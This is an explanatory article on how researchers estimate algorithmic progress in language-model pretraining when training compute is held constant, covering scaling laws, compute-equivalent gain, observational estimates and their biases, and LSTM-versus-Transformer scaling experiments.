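# Algorithmic progress in language-model pretraining when compute is held constant

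## What does it mean to hold compute constant?

Pretraining is the first phase of building a large language model. A neural network predicts a huge body of text one piece at a time, and an optimizer adjusts the network's internal numbers, called parameters, to improve later predictions. Those predictions have improved enormously since about 2012 because developers put many orders of magnitude more computation into each model and researchers found better architectures, training procedures and data.

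The effect of better ideas is hard to separate from the effect of more compute. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimated in 2024 that the computation needed for a given quality of prediction halves about every eight months. Progress might have been slower without growth in compute, because some ideas may help mainly in very large models. Part of the measured progress would then not have appeared if models had stayed small.

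### Loss and its floor

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each position in a text, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Its loss at that position is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came, so the loss is close to zero when that probability is close to one and grows as the probability falls. The pretraining loss is the average of these losses over text that the model did not see in training. It is also called cross-entropy and is measured in nats per token.

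Perplexity is $e$ raised to the power of the loss, so it measures the same thing on another scale. At a loss of 3 nats, the perplexity is about 20, which means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. A model that gave each of those tokens equal probability would have a loss of about 10.8 nats.

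No model can reach zero loss, because text is partly unpredictable. The loss that even a perfect predictor would have is called the irreducible loss. The rest of a model's loss is the reducible loss, the only part that compute or better algorithms can remove. Researchers can't observe the irreducible loss directly, so they infer it by fitting a curve to the losses of many trained models and finding where it levels off. Their estimates differ. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, got 1.69 nats. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from a published figure, refitted the curve and got 1.82. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, use 1.9 for C4, a public collection of web text, and cite estimates from 1.68 to 2.01 for other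 collections.

This spread comes partly from real differences in how predictable the texts are and partly from fitting error. Even a small error in the floor can substantially change the estimate of how much a model can still improve. A model with a loss of 2.00 has 0.31 nats left to remove if the floor is 1.69, but only 0.18 if the floor is 1.82.

### Compute and the scaling law

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations in a model's final training run, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations, mostly single multiplications and additions). A simple rule gives a good estimate:

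$$C \approx 6ND$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. Kaplan and colleagues derive the 6 by counting operations per parameter for each token. To predict a token, the network uses each parameter in roughly one multiplication and one addition, or 2 operations. Working backwards through the network to find how each parameter should change takes about twice as many, which adds 4. The rule leaves out some smaller terms, such as the computation that grows with the length of the text the model looks back over.

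Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. The rule gives about $5.9 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP of training compute.

Since the same budget can buy a large model that reads little or a small model that reads a lot, developers need to know how loss depends on both. Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models and fitted this formula:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

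$E$ is the irreducible loss. The $N$ term is the penalty for having a finite network, and the $D$ term is the penalty for training on a finite amount of text. Each penalty shrinks as a power of $N$ or $D$, so it never reaches zero, and each equal reduction requires a larger increase in $N$ or $D$ than the last.

Gopher, an earlier model, used about the same compute as Chinchilla but divided it differently, with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. With the coefficients that Besiroglu and colleagues fitted, the formula gives Gopher penalties of 0.05 for size and 0.13 for data, and a loss of 2.00. It gives Chinchilla penalties of about 0.08 each and a loss of 1.97. The difference in loss is small in absolute terms, but it is about a seventh of Gopher's reducible loss, and it came from dividing the compute differently.

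If a developer always picks the best split, the formula simplifies to $L = E + kC^{-a}$, where $C$ is compute, $k$ is a constant and $a = \alpha\beta/(\alpha+\beta)$ is the scaling exponent. The refitted coefficients give an exponent of about 0.18, so ten times the compute removes roughly a third of the reducible loss. The coefficients of Hoffmann and colleagues give about 0.155, so the same increase removes roughly three tenths.

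Besiroglu and colleagues traced the disagreement between the two fits to the same experiments to an optimizer that stopped too early in the original fit, a problem made worse by rounding in the published numbers. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tested how well this kind of formula, fitted on smaller runs, predicts larger ones, and its predictions got worse as the gap in compute widened. An estimate of loss at a compute budget that somebody has used therefore deserves more trust than one extrapolated over several orders of magnitude.

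Training compute budgets have grown by many orders of magnitude. Epoch AI estimates that a recurrent-network language model from Johns Hopkins University took about $5.4 \times 10^{16}$ FLOP in 2010, GPT-3 took $3 \times 10^{23}$ in 2020, and GPT-4 took $2 \times 10^{25}$ in 2023. The largest training run in Epoch AI's summary of its findings, for Grok 4, took about $5 \times 10^{26}$, nearly ten billion times the 2010 figure. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, as of late 2026, training compute for frontier language models has grown by a factor of 5 a year since 2020 (90% interval 4 to 6). That is a doubling every 5.2 months and a total increase of about 10,000-fold.

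The counterfactuals that follow hold the number of operations constant, not spending. Chip performance per dollar has risen 49% a year since 2023, according to the same Epoch AI dashboard, so a laboratory with a fixed chip budget would still see its compute grow.

### Measuring an algorithm in units of compute

Researchers often express an algorithmic improvement as the compute it saves, because the same drop in loss can be easy or hard to achieve depending on the starting point. A drop of 0.1 nats is easy to get at a loss of 4 and very hard to get near the lowest achievable loss.

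*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) describes a procedure for measuring techniques that developers apply after pretraining, and the same procedure applies directly to pretraining. Researchers train a model with the new technique on some amount of compute and record how well it does. They then estimate how much compute a model without the technique would need to do equally well. The compute-equivalent gain, or CEG, is the second amount divided by the first.

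If the old method needs 3 units of compute to reach a certain loss and the new one needs 1, the new method's compute-equivalent gain (CEG) is 3. Similarly, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu et al., 2024) gives the example of an innovation that halves the compute needed, which has a CEG of 2. Effective compute is the actual training compute multiplied by the CEG, so 1 unit used with the new method counts as 3 units used with the old one.

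Gundlach and colleagues use "algorithm" broadly to mean everything in the training method except the amount of compute. This includes the architecture, the optimizer and its settings, and the division of the budget between parameters and tokens. The quality of the training text is better named separately. A newsletter essay from Epoch AI argues that "software progress" is a better term than "algorithmic progress" because data may account for most of the progress.

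Forecasters like effective compute because it combines growth in training compute and algorithmic efficiency into one number. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses the step from GPT-2 to GPT-4 as an example. Training compute rose roughly 10,000-fold, and algorithmic efficiency, assumed to triple each year for four years, adds another factor of about 80, so effective compute rose about 800,000-fold. Multiplying the two is harmless as a description of GPT-4, but applying the factor of 80 to a model of GPT-2's size is risky because it assumes the algorithms would have improved efficiency as much at that size.

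That depends on how a new algorithm moves the loss curve. On a graph of reducible loss against training compute, with both axes logarithmic, a power law is a straight line sloping down. A scale-independent improvement shifts the whole line to the left without changing its slope. The horizontal gap between the old and new lines is then the same everywhere, so a method that saves two thirds of the compute in a small run also saves two thirds in a huge one.

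Another kind of improvement makes the line steeper, so the gap between the two lines widens as compute increases. This is the most important case of a scale-dependent improvement, which is any change whose CEG varies with compute. The new line could also be less steep, in which case the advantage shrinks as models grow and may even reverse. Gundlach and colleagues report such a difference in slope between the Transformer, the architecture behind current language models, and the LSTM, an older recurrent design.

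In an invented example, the old algorithm has a scaling exponent of 0.10 and the new one 0.12. Setting their reducible losses equal shows that the CEG grows as the new run's compute to the power $0.12/0.10 - 1 = 0.2$. A CEG of 3 at $10^{18}$ FLOP therefore becomes 30 at $10^{23}$ FLOP. If compute grows fivefold each year, this increase takes about seven years, with the CEG rising 38% a year.

In this example, nobody invents anything after the new algorithm appears. A statistician who compared each year's largest model with the old algorithm would still measure steady algorithmic progress of 38% a year. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* describes this error of mistaking one algorithm's growing advantage for a series of further discoveries. The neutral term for what the statistician measures is apparent algorithmic progress. If every run had stayed at $10^{18}$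 FLOP, the statistician would have measured one jump to 3 and no further progress.

When the slopes differ, a CEG means little without the compute at which it was measured and whether that was the old method's budget or the new one's. Davidson and colleagues start from the new method's budget, while Gundlach and colleagues define the gain as a function of the old method's budget. Both conventions give the same constant for a parallel shift, but when the lines diverge, the two conventions assign the same gain to different compute budgets. If the old algorithm stops improving at some loss, the ratio is undefined below that loss, because no amount of compute will get the old algorithm there.

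### Three different counterfactuals

"What if compute had not grown?" can mean at least three things, and arguments about AI progress often slide from one to another.

(a) *What loss results from training with today's algorithms on a past compute budget?* This question has the most direct evidence, because anyone with a few processors can do small training runs. Gundlach and colleagues ran their final experiments in three days on eight graphics processors and fitted their curves from $10^{16}$ FLOP upwards, a range that includes the Johns Hopkins budget of 2010. A comparison at that size therefore needs no long extrapolation.

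A fair test must define "today's algorithms" carefully. Settings that suit a giant model may be poor for a tiny one, so they need to be retuned. Modern training text is also a problem, since larger models generated some of it. The essay from Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, a small model that learned from a bigger one called BERT and kept 97% of its capabilities for 3% of its training compute. The 3% covers only DistilBERT's own training, which depended on BERT having already been trained. If the aim is to remove the growth in compute from history, the test must exclude the larger teacher model too.

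(b) *If total compute, including experiments, had been frozen at some past date, which algorithms would researchers have found?* Total compute is the training compute of the final run plus the experiment compute, which is used for trial runs in search of better methods. Final training runs account for a minority of spending on research and development compute, according to the title of a March 2026 newsletter in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Freezing only the compute for final runs would therefore leave most research and development compute unrestricted.

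No experiment can settle (b), because it asks what researchers would have discovered if compute had stayed fixed. If large trial runs revealed the good ideas, researchers would have found fewer of them without those runs, and the loss from (a) is too optimistic as an answer to (b). But *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) raises the possibility that the field produced algorithms suited to large runs because it was scaling up, and that a lasting shortage of compute would have led researchers to look for methods that make more of small runs. In that case (a) could be too pessimistic, since it tests only the algorithms developed while the field was scaling up.

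(c) *If compute were frozen from now on, how fast would progress continue?* Forecasters and governments care about this question most, and the past is an imperfect guide to it. A freeze today would stop growth but leave an enormous stock of compute, enough for trial runs far larger than any final run of 2012. Improvements that researchers have already found would keep their value at today's scale but would no longer gain value from growth in scale. Further progress would depend on how many undiscovered improvements work at today's scale, and on whether people or automated researchers can find them without larger experiments.

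A low answer to (a) does not directly imply a low answer to (c). Forethought points out that evidence for scale-dependence pushes the forecast in both directions. It lowers the estimate of how fast algorithms improved at constant compute, but it also weakens the reason to expect future progress to resemble past progress, since the methods researchers can find at $10^{27}$ FLOP may be quite unlike those they could find at $10^{18}$.

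## What do records of past models say about compute and algorithms?

Since 2012, researchers have published the sizes, training sets and test scores of hundreds of language models. Anyone can use these records to estimate algorithmic progress without training new models. The best-known attempt is *Algorithmic progress in language models*, the source of the eight-month halving time. It is based on the idea that if a 2022 model matches a 2018 model with less compute, something other than compute must have improved.

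Ho and colleagues gathered about 410 models from 226 papers and ran their own evaluations on 25 of them. They compared perplexity on three standard test sets: WikiText-103 and WikiText-2, both drawn from Wikipedia articles, and the Penn Treebank, an older collection of mostly newspaper text. The analysis also required each model's publication date, parameter count and training-set size, which were available for about 231 models. These date from 2012 to 2023 and span roughly eight orders of magnitude of compute. The researchers left out models that look up text while answering or that learned from a teacher model, because these scale differently. They also removed roughly 50 more by keeping at most three models per paper, because including many near-identical models would make the result look more certain than it is.

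### Turning calendar time into compute

The analysis starts from the loss formula of Hoffmann and colleagues and changes one thing. Each parameter and each token counts for more the later a model appears:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = N e^{\alpha'(Y-Y_0)}, \qquad D_{\text{eff}} = D e^{\beta'(Y-Y_0)}$$

$Y$ is the publication date in years, $Y_0$ is a reference date, and $\alpha'$ and $\beta'$ are yearly growth rates. With $\beta' = 0.69$, for example, a token in one year does the work of two tokens the year before. With $t = Y - Y_0$ for the years since the reference date, the loss formula becomes

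$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}\, e^{\alpha_{\text{year}} t}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}\, e^{\beta_{\text{year}} t}}$$

where $\alpha_{\text{year}} = \alpha\alpha'$ and $\beta_{\text{year}} = \beta\beta'$. Nothing in this equation records which architecture or optimizer a model used. Progress is whatever the date explains after size and data have explained what they can. In the main fit, $A$ and $B$ differ between test sets, while the exponents and yearly rates are the same for all three. The researchers set $E$ to zero because their data could not pin down the floor.

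Effective data doubles when $e^{\beta' T} = 2$, so its doubling time is

$$T_D = \frac{\beta}{\beta_{\text{year}}}\ln 2$$

and the doubling time for effective parameters, $T_N$, has the same form. Compute is proportional to $N$ times $D$, so the two growth rates add up:

$$\frac{1}{T_C} = \frac{1}{T_N} + \frac{1}{T_D}$$

The NeurIPS version of the paper has $\beta = 0.030$ and $\beta_{\text{year}} = 0.038$, which makes $T_D$ about 0.55 years, or 6.6 months. The yearly coefficient for parameters is practically zero, so $T_N$ hardly matters. Refitting on 100 random resamples of the data (bootstrapping) gave a median doubling time for effective compute of 6.1 months.

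Almost all of the measured progress is therefore in the data term, but the equation doesn't separate algorithms that learn more from the same text from a better choice of text. Better text can have a large effect. Ho and colleagues cite a 1.3-billion-parameter model whose perplexity on WikiText fell from 8.27 to 5.59 when its developers added Wikipedia and other high-quality text without enlarging the training set. Ho and colleagues estimate that a year of algorithmic progress lowers perplexity by about 10%, so this change of data lowered it by as much as three to four years of progress would. They expect that shift to affect only a few models in their collection, but they say that their halving time covers algorithms and data quality together.

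### How certain is the eight-month figure?

The first version of *Algorithmic progress in language models* put the halving time at about 8 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. The NeurIPS abstract keeps the 8 months but has a 90% interval of 2 to 22. A lower confidence level normally makes an interval narrower, so the uncertainty grew by more than these numbers suggest. The full paper has figures that allow a comparison at the same level:

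| Version | Preferred equation: median (95% interval) | Several equations pooled: median (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| First version | 8.4 months (4.5 to 14.3) | 7.8 months (1.5 to 17.6) |
| NeurIPS version | 6.1 months (2.4 to 14.8) | 7.5 months (0.9 to 24.6) |

Between the versions, the researchers rechecked the data and corrected errors. They also changed which fits they pooled. The first version combined the ten best-performing fits, several of which could be the same equation with different settings, while the NeurIPS version combines different equations. The interval given in the abstract also changed, from the one for the preferred equation to the wider pooled one.

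If the required compute halves every 8 months, it falls by a factor of 2.8 a year. The yearly factor is about 1.5 for a halving time of 22 months and 64 for one of 2 months. Ho and colleagues are sceptical of the fast end of this range, but their data don't exclude it. The slow end would change many forecasts.

Seemingly minor choices also change the estimate. The preferred equation counts each token in the training set once, however many times the model trained on it. When the researchers counted repeats as well, the median fell to 3.0 months. When they also assumed a single pass for models whose papers did not report the number of passes, it fell to 1.7 months, with an interval that included no progress. They have good reason to prefer the original count, since repeated training on the same text brings diminishing returns, but the spread shows that the data alone leave the estimate very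 uncertain.

A cruder check, which doesn't use the equation, compares an older model with later ones that reached about the same perplexity with less compute. The halving time is 11.7 months when the older model is Megatron-LM, a large Transformer, and 16.6 months when it is ALiBi, a Transformer variant. Both are longer than the preferred estimate but within the pooled interval. Few models qualify for such comparisons, and the result depends on the choice of reference model.

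Even the central estimate is hard to take literally over nine years. If the compute needed to reach a given performance halved every 7.5 months from 2014 to 2023, the compute-equivalent gain would be about 22,000-fold, while physical compute grew about a million-fold. Yet no comparison in the data shows a compute-equivalent gain of even 10,000-fold. Ho and colleagues warn that their work is not compelling evidence that a very small model with every modern method could match a much larger one. This is the paper's most important caveat for the constant-compute counterfactual, because that counterfactual concerns small models with modern methods.

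### Dividing the credit

The loss formula isn't additive, so how much of the improvement between two models came from scale and how much from algorithms depends on the order in which the changes happen. In an invented example, more compute halves perplexity and better algorithms cut it by a fifth, taking it from 100 to 40. Compute accounts for 50 of the 60 points removed if it comes first, but only 40 if it comes after algorithms, which account for the rest in each case.

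The Shapley value, a method from cooperative game theory for dividing a joint payoff, averages each factor's contribution over every order in which the factors could be added. Here compute accounts for 45 points of the fall (75%) and algorithms for 15 (25%). The shares always add up to the whole and don't depend on an arbitrary choice of order.

Ho and colleagues applied this to the perplexities that their fitted equation predicts for pairs of well-known models. Between a 2012 recurrent network and GPT-3, they attribute 50.2% of the improvement to more parameters, 26.0% to more data and 24.4% to more efficient use of data (the sum exceeds 100% because of rounding). Across all pairs, they attribute 60 to 95% to compute and 5 to 40% to algorithms. The algorithmic share is smallest for recent pairs, at 5 to 13% for those starting from a 2018 Transformer. They attribute this mainly to faster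 growth in compute rather than slower algorithmic progress. The shares are based on point estimates, and Ho and colleagues present them as illustrative.

The 5 to 40% is a Shapley share, which averages the contribution of algorithms over two orders, one in which algorithms improve first and one in which compute grows first. The share of the improvement that would have occurred without growth in compute depends only on the first order, so it can differ from the Shapley share. In the invented example, algorithms alone take perplexity from 100 to 80, which is a third of the total fall, but their Shapley share is a quarter. Estimating the improvement without growth in compute also requires the equation to be right about new algorithms in small models. The equation's parallel shift assumes that a new algorithm gives the same proportional benefit at every size.

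The same limitation affects the paper's estimate for the Transformer. The researchers modeled the Transformer's effect as a constant multiplier on the predicted loss and found that it lowers loss by 5.4%. At $10^{25}$ FLOP, that is equivalent to using 9.6 times more compute (90% interval 4.3 to 34.5), or about 23% of all algorithmic gains over nine years on a logarithmic scale. At $10^{22}$ FLOP, it is equivalent to using 8.4 times more. Because the multiplier is the same for all sizes, it can't show whether the Transformer's advantage grows with compute, so the similarity of the two numbers isn't evidence against such growth.

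### Year and compute rise together

The method separates the effect of a model's date from the effect of its size, which requires some models that are unusually small or large for their year. If every developer had increased compute at exactly the same pace, date and compute would be perfectly correlated, and no statistical technique could separate their effects.

The estimated split between compute and algorithms is sensitive to the scaling exponent, as some invented numbers close to the real ones show. Suppose the logarithm of loss falls by 0.10 a year while compute grows fourfold a year. If the exponent is 0.05, compute explains about 0.07 of the yearly fall and the remaining 0.03 is attributed to the date, so algorithmic efficiency doubles every 13 or 14 months. If the exponent is 0.04, compute explains 0.055, the remaining 0.045 is attributed to the date, and efficiency doubles every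 seven and a half months. Lowering the exponent by 0.01 nearly halves the doubling time because more of the improvement is attributed to the date, and that larger remainder is then divided by a smaller exponent.

Past language models include many small runs with old algorithms and many large runs with new ones, but far fewer very small runs with new algorithms and hardly any very large runs with old ones. Ho and colleagues list this overlap between newer algorithms and larger runs as a limitation, along with the scarcity of data before 2017. Their collection does include recent models of modest size, which are mostly enough to separate the effects of compute and algorithms, but not precisely.

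Researchers could fill the gap by training such models themselves, but techniques for large models often do worse than older methods in small ones, as a participant explains in a discussion of the same method applied to image recognition, under the post *Revisiting algorithmic progress*. Developers have little reason to make new algorithms work well with very little compute, so the records may make progress look more dependent on compute than it has to be. This bias is opposite to the one that attributes gains from scale to the date, and nobody has measured both on the same data.

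### A shift or a steeper line?

Later algorithms may have made the loss line steeper as well as shifting it. Ho and colleagues tested three equations that allow for this. The first gives Transformers and other architectures separate exponents and keeps the yearly trend. The second drops the trend and lets the exponents change over time. The third has both a trend and changing exponents.

They compared the equations by cross-validation, fitting each equation on all models but one, predicting the one left out, and repeating this for every model. The text of the paper puts the preferred equation slightly ahead of all three alternatives. But in the NeurIPS version's table of errors, the equation with separate exponents for Transformers has a lower error than the preferred one at every setting, about 0.044 against 0.047 at their best settings. The equation with both a yearly trend and changing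 exponents is also slightly better than the preferred one, at 0.046. Only the equation without a yearly trend does badly. Its error is about 0.064 at most settings, no better than that of an equation with no algorithmic progress.

The records support something beyond exponents that drift smoothly with time, but they do not show that the exponents stayed fixed. The researchers argue that changes in the exponents are negligible, because the fitted rates of change are only about 0.001 to 0.01 and the yearly trend accounts for most of the progress when a model includes both. But the exponents in the preferred equation are only 0.030 for data and 0.083 for parameters, so a small absolute change can matter a great deal. A smooth change over time also poorly describes a sudden switch from LSTMs to Transformers.

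The preferred equation and its close rivals make similar predictions for existing models, so cross-validation can hardly separate them, but their predictions can differ sharply for a modern algorithm at 2012 levels of compute. The paper itself includes a gain that varies with scale. Dividing compute between parameters and tokens as Chinchilla did, rather than as Kaplan and colleagues had earlier advised, reduces the compute needed by a factor of 1.25 at the size of GPT-2 and 1.6 at the size of PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model from Google. The paper's first version gave 1.75 and 4. *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024), an essay by Anson Ho, acknowledges that the method averages over different levels of performance to get one growth rate and assumes a form of scaling law that is unlikely to be exactly true. Experiments that vary architecture and compute separately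 are much better suited to detecting a change in slope.

### Good algorithms and large budgets

The problem would remain even if every improvement were a perfect parallel shift. Whitfill (2025) points out in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* that the equation gives all models of the same date the same algorithmic quality. In reality, some laboratories have better methods than others, and laboratories choose their compute budgets knowing roughly how good their methods are, for instance from smaller experiments. Compute therefore depends partly on algorithmic quality, which the records don't contain.

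Whitfill works this out for the data term, ignoring the parameter term and the floor. Let $\epsilon$ be the amount by which a model's algorithm uses data better than its date predicts. Let $g$ be the true yearly rate of progress, and $s$ the yearly growth in the logarithm of training-set size. Finally, let $r$ measure how strongly $\epsilon$ goes together with training-set size among models of similar date (formally, their covariance divided by the variance in log size that the date does not explain). In a large sample, Whitfill's result is equivalent to

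$$\text{estimated rate} = \frac{g - rs}{1 + r}$$

The estimate is correct when $r = 0$. If better laboratories also use more data, $r$ is positive, and the regression attributes part of the effect of their skill to data. This makes the estimated exponent too large and the estimated progress too small. A negative $r$ has the opposite effect. Suppose the true rate is 0.45 a year and training sets double every year, so $s$ is about 0.7. The estimated rate is then 0.26 if $r$ is 0.2 and 0.74 if $r$ is −0.2.

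The correlation between algorithm quality and training-set size could be positive or negative. A company with an excellent data team may well have excellent algorithms too, but a company with better algorithms may build a leading model with a modest training set and see no reason to pay for more data. Whitfill does not claim to know which effect dominates. To gauge the possible error, he simulated data using the real dates and training-set sizes from Ho and colleagues' collection and a true rate of 45% a year. The standard method gave an estimate of 16.5% when the correlation was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. These estimates depend heavily on how much laboratories differ in algorithm quality, which he had to assume, and he advises against taking the exact magnitudes too seriously.

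Whitfill's only evidence on the direction of the error compares two estimates of the exponent for data. The estimate is about 0.37 in controlled experiments, in which the algorithm stays the same, and about 0.04 in the first version of Ho and colleagues' paper. The rate of progress is $\beta_{\text{year}}$ divided by this exponent, $\beta$, so an exponent nine times too small would overstate progress by a factor of about nine. Whitfill calls this very much a first pass and notes that the two results could differ for many other reasons.

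One such reason, which could account for most of the gap, is that the 0.37 comes from a formula with a floor on the loss and the 0.04 from a formula without one. At Gopher's size, the data penalty is about 0.13 nats of a total loss of 2.00, so 1% more data lowers the total by roughly 0.024%. A curve without a floor would need an exponent of 0.024 to have the same slope at that point. Leaving out the floor would shrink the yearly coefficient in the same proportion, so the ratio of the two, which is the rate of progress, would not change. Ho and colleagues doubt that the floor matters, because an equation that included one gave similar exponents. But the floor they estimated for WikiText-103 was zero, which made that equation practically the same as the one without a floor. The factor of nine is therefore weak evidence, but the argument about selection does not depend on it.

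Whitfill suggests that experimenters assign algorithms and compute themselves, so that the laboratories' choices don't affect the results. If that isn't possible, he suggests that statisticians look for an outside event that changed how much compute laboratories had without changing their methods.

### Later estimates use test scores

Newer studies cover more models, but they usually measure performance on benchmarks instead of loss. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) analysed 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. It measures performance by the score on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, corrected for guessing and then converted to log-odds. A regression explains this score by training compute, release period and developer. Ten major developers each have their own term, and the rest are grouped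 into small, medium and large developers, with one term per group. This deals with part of the selection problem, because the error term no longer includes lasting differences between the major developers, though it still includes most of the differences among the others.

In their fit, a tenfold increase in compute raises the log-odds by 0.79. Release in the last period, July 2024 to March 2025, raises them by 0.69 relative to release in the first, which ended in September 2023. The gain shared by all developers was therefore equivalent to multiplying compute by $10^{0.69/0.79}$, or about 7.5. That total agrees well with a halving time of six to eight months, but the timing does not, because the coefficient for the middle period is already 0.70 and steady halving would have produced further gains after it. For the 122 models from major developers alone, the coefficients imply a gain of only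 about 2.2 times, which is statistically indistinguishable from no gain.

Mertens and colleagues also split those 122 models at the median of compute. Their coefficients imply a shared gain of about 51-fold among the larger models and 1.7-fold among the smaller ones. This is at best weak evidence that recent improvements helped large runs more, because each half has only 61 models and the estimate for the smaller ones is very uncertain. Their main test of whether the value of compute changed over time found no significant difference.

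Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90% of performance at the frontier to compute. Between Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.5, the best-scoring models of the first and last periods, compute grew nearly 5,000-fold in their data, and scaling alone accounts for more than the entire rise in score. The calculation uses a figure of about $4 \times 10^{27}$ FLOP for GPT-4.5, about eight times Epoch AI's figure for Grok 4. The GPT-4.5 figure comes from a website of unofficial estimates, which Mertens and colleagues acknowledge are very uncertain. When they repeated the analysis without the models whose compute figures came from that website, scaling remained the largest factor.

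Their results also bear on Whitfill's argument, because they show that quality differs enough among models from the same year to cause serious bias. After accounting for date and compute, the most efficient developer gets about 61 times as much out of its compute as small developers do. Within single companies, models at the 90th percentile are 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th. Developers of larger models appear somewhat less efficient, which would make the standard method overstate progress, but this estimate is too imprecise to rely on.

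Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* surveys estimates of this broader kind and concludes that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls several-fold each year, perhaps tenfold or more. It also calls these estimates incredibly uncertain because they depend on limited observational data and doubtful statistical assumptions.

None of these figures is an estimate of progress in pretraining loss, even if some are close to such estimates. A developer can raise a test score by fine-tuning the model after pretraining, without making it any better at predicting ordinary text. In the data of Mertens and colleagues, 770 of the leaderboard's models derive from 211 base models. Variants of one base model share a pretraining run, so differences in their scores must come largely from what developers did afterwards. Training with a teacher model can also raise scores by using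 compute that goes uncounted, as with DistilBERT.

The measured rate also depends on the benchmark. On a set of difficult mathematics problems, the shared gain over the same years is 11-fold instead of 7.5-fold, and the gap between efficient and inefficient models is 186-fold instead of 41-fold, possibly because some developers worked on mathematics in particular. Developers can't target loss on ordinary text in the same way. A compute-equivalent gain measured on MMLU-Pro therefore can't be put into a loss formula or used to work out how far a small model's loss would have fallen.

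## Do new architectures gain more from larger training runs?

An experimenter can separate effects that are mixed together in historical records by training an old and a new architecture on the same text at several sizes. Gundlach and colleagues did this after they found a discrepancy. In small models, the innovations from 2012 to 2023 that they tested together reduced the compute needed for a given loss by a factor of only 7.9. Adding published estimates for better data, better tokenizers (the rules that split text into tokens) and mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token, raised the total to about 76. The historical estimate was 22,000. Either that estimate was far too high, or some innovations reduce compute by a much larger factor in large models than in small ones.

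### Training the architectures side by side

An LSTM (long short-term memory network) reads text one token at a time and compresses what it has read into a fixed-size memory. A Transformer keeps a separate representation of every token in its window and can draw on any of them directly when predicting the next token, through a mechanism called attention.

Gundlach and colleagues trained three families of models with roughly 1.6 to 29 million parameters on C4. The first was a generic LSTM that researchers could have built in 2012. The second, the "Modern" Transformer, used design choices common by 2023. The third, the "Retro" Transformer, reversed four of those choices to resemble the original Transformer of 2017. Comparing the two Transformers shows what the later refinements added, and comparing the Retro Transformer with the LSTM shows the effect of switching architectures.

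A fair comparison requires good settings for every family, above all a good learning rate, which controls how far the optimizer moves the parameters at each step. According to the appendix to the first version, the researchers gave each family the same amount of tuning. For at least four sizes in each family, they tried learning rates from 0.001 to 0.1 and then searched more finely. They fitted a power law relating the best rate to network width and used it to set the rate at all sizes.

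The researchers trained each model on 40 tokens per parameter, twice the ratio that Hoffmann and colleagues recommended, so that no run would stop before its most efficient point. For each family, they then took the lowest loss that any run had reached at each level of compute and fitted a power law to the reducible part of that loss.

The scaling exponent was 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the Modern Transformer. Increasing compute tenfold therefore cuts reducible loss by about 14% for the LSTM and 19% for the Modern Transformer. The Retro Transformer had almost the same exponent as the Modern Transformer, so most of the difference came with the change from LSTM to Transformer.

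A Transformer reaches a loss of 5.3 nats with about $10^{15}$ FLOP. The LSTM needs 7.9 times as much compute based on the fitted curves, or 5.9 times based on the individual training curves. At a lower loss, the Transformer's advantage grows to 29-fold, and extrapolating to 2017 levels of compute gives 77-fold.

Even the 29-fold gain seems to depend on some extrapolation. The exponents imply that the Transformer reaches the second loss with about $3 \times 10^{16}$ FLOP, so the LSTM would need more than $8 \times 10^{17}$ FLOP. Training a model with 29 million parameters on 40 tokens per parameter takes only about $2 \times 10^{17}$ FLOP.

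Most earlier estimates of the Transformer's gain are lower than 77-fold. The first version of the paper cites *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson and colleagues, 2025) for a 20- to 50-fold gain at around $10^{19}$ FLOP. It also attributes a 60-fold gain to Ho and colleagues, but the NeurIPS version of their paper reports only a 9.6-fold gain, even at $10^{25}$ FLOP.

### The gain between two power laws

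The growth of the gain follows from the two exponents. Let the old algorithm's reducible loss be $k_o C^{-a}$ and the new one's $k_n C^{-b}$, where $b$ is larger than $a$. The two algorithms reach the same loss when their budgets, $C_o$ and $C_n$, satisfy

$$k_o C_o^{-a} = k_n C_n^{-b}$$

The compute-equivalent gain is $C_o/C_n$. Solving for $C_o$ and dividing by $C_n$ gives the gain in terms of the new algorithm's budget:

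$$\frac{C_o}{C_n} = \left(\frac{k_o}{k_n}\right)^{1/a} C_n^{\,b/a-1}$$

Solving for $C_n$ instead gives it in terms of the old algorithm's budget:

$$\frac{C_o}{C_n} = \left(\frac{k_o}{k_n}\right)^{1/b} C_o^{\,1-a/b}$$

With the measured exponents, $b/a-1$ is about 0.39 and $1-a/b$ is about 0.28. The gain therefore grows 2.4-fold for every tenfold increase in the Transformer's budget and 1.9-fold for every tenfold increase in the LSTM's. These rates are consistent because both are calculated from the same two lines. When the Transformer's budget rises tenfold, the LSTM needs about 24 times as much compute as before to perform as well, and 24 to the power 0.28 is again about 2.4.

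Over a wide range of compute, the size of the gain depends heavily on whose budget is used. If we start from the 7.9-fold gain at $10^{15}$ FLOP, the gain at $10^{20}$ FLOP is about 690-fold if that is the Transformer's budget and about 110-fold if it is the LSTM's. The first figure is how many times more compute an LSTM would need to match that Transformer, and the second is how many times less a Transformer would need to match that LSTM.

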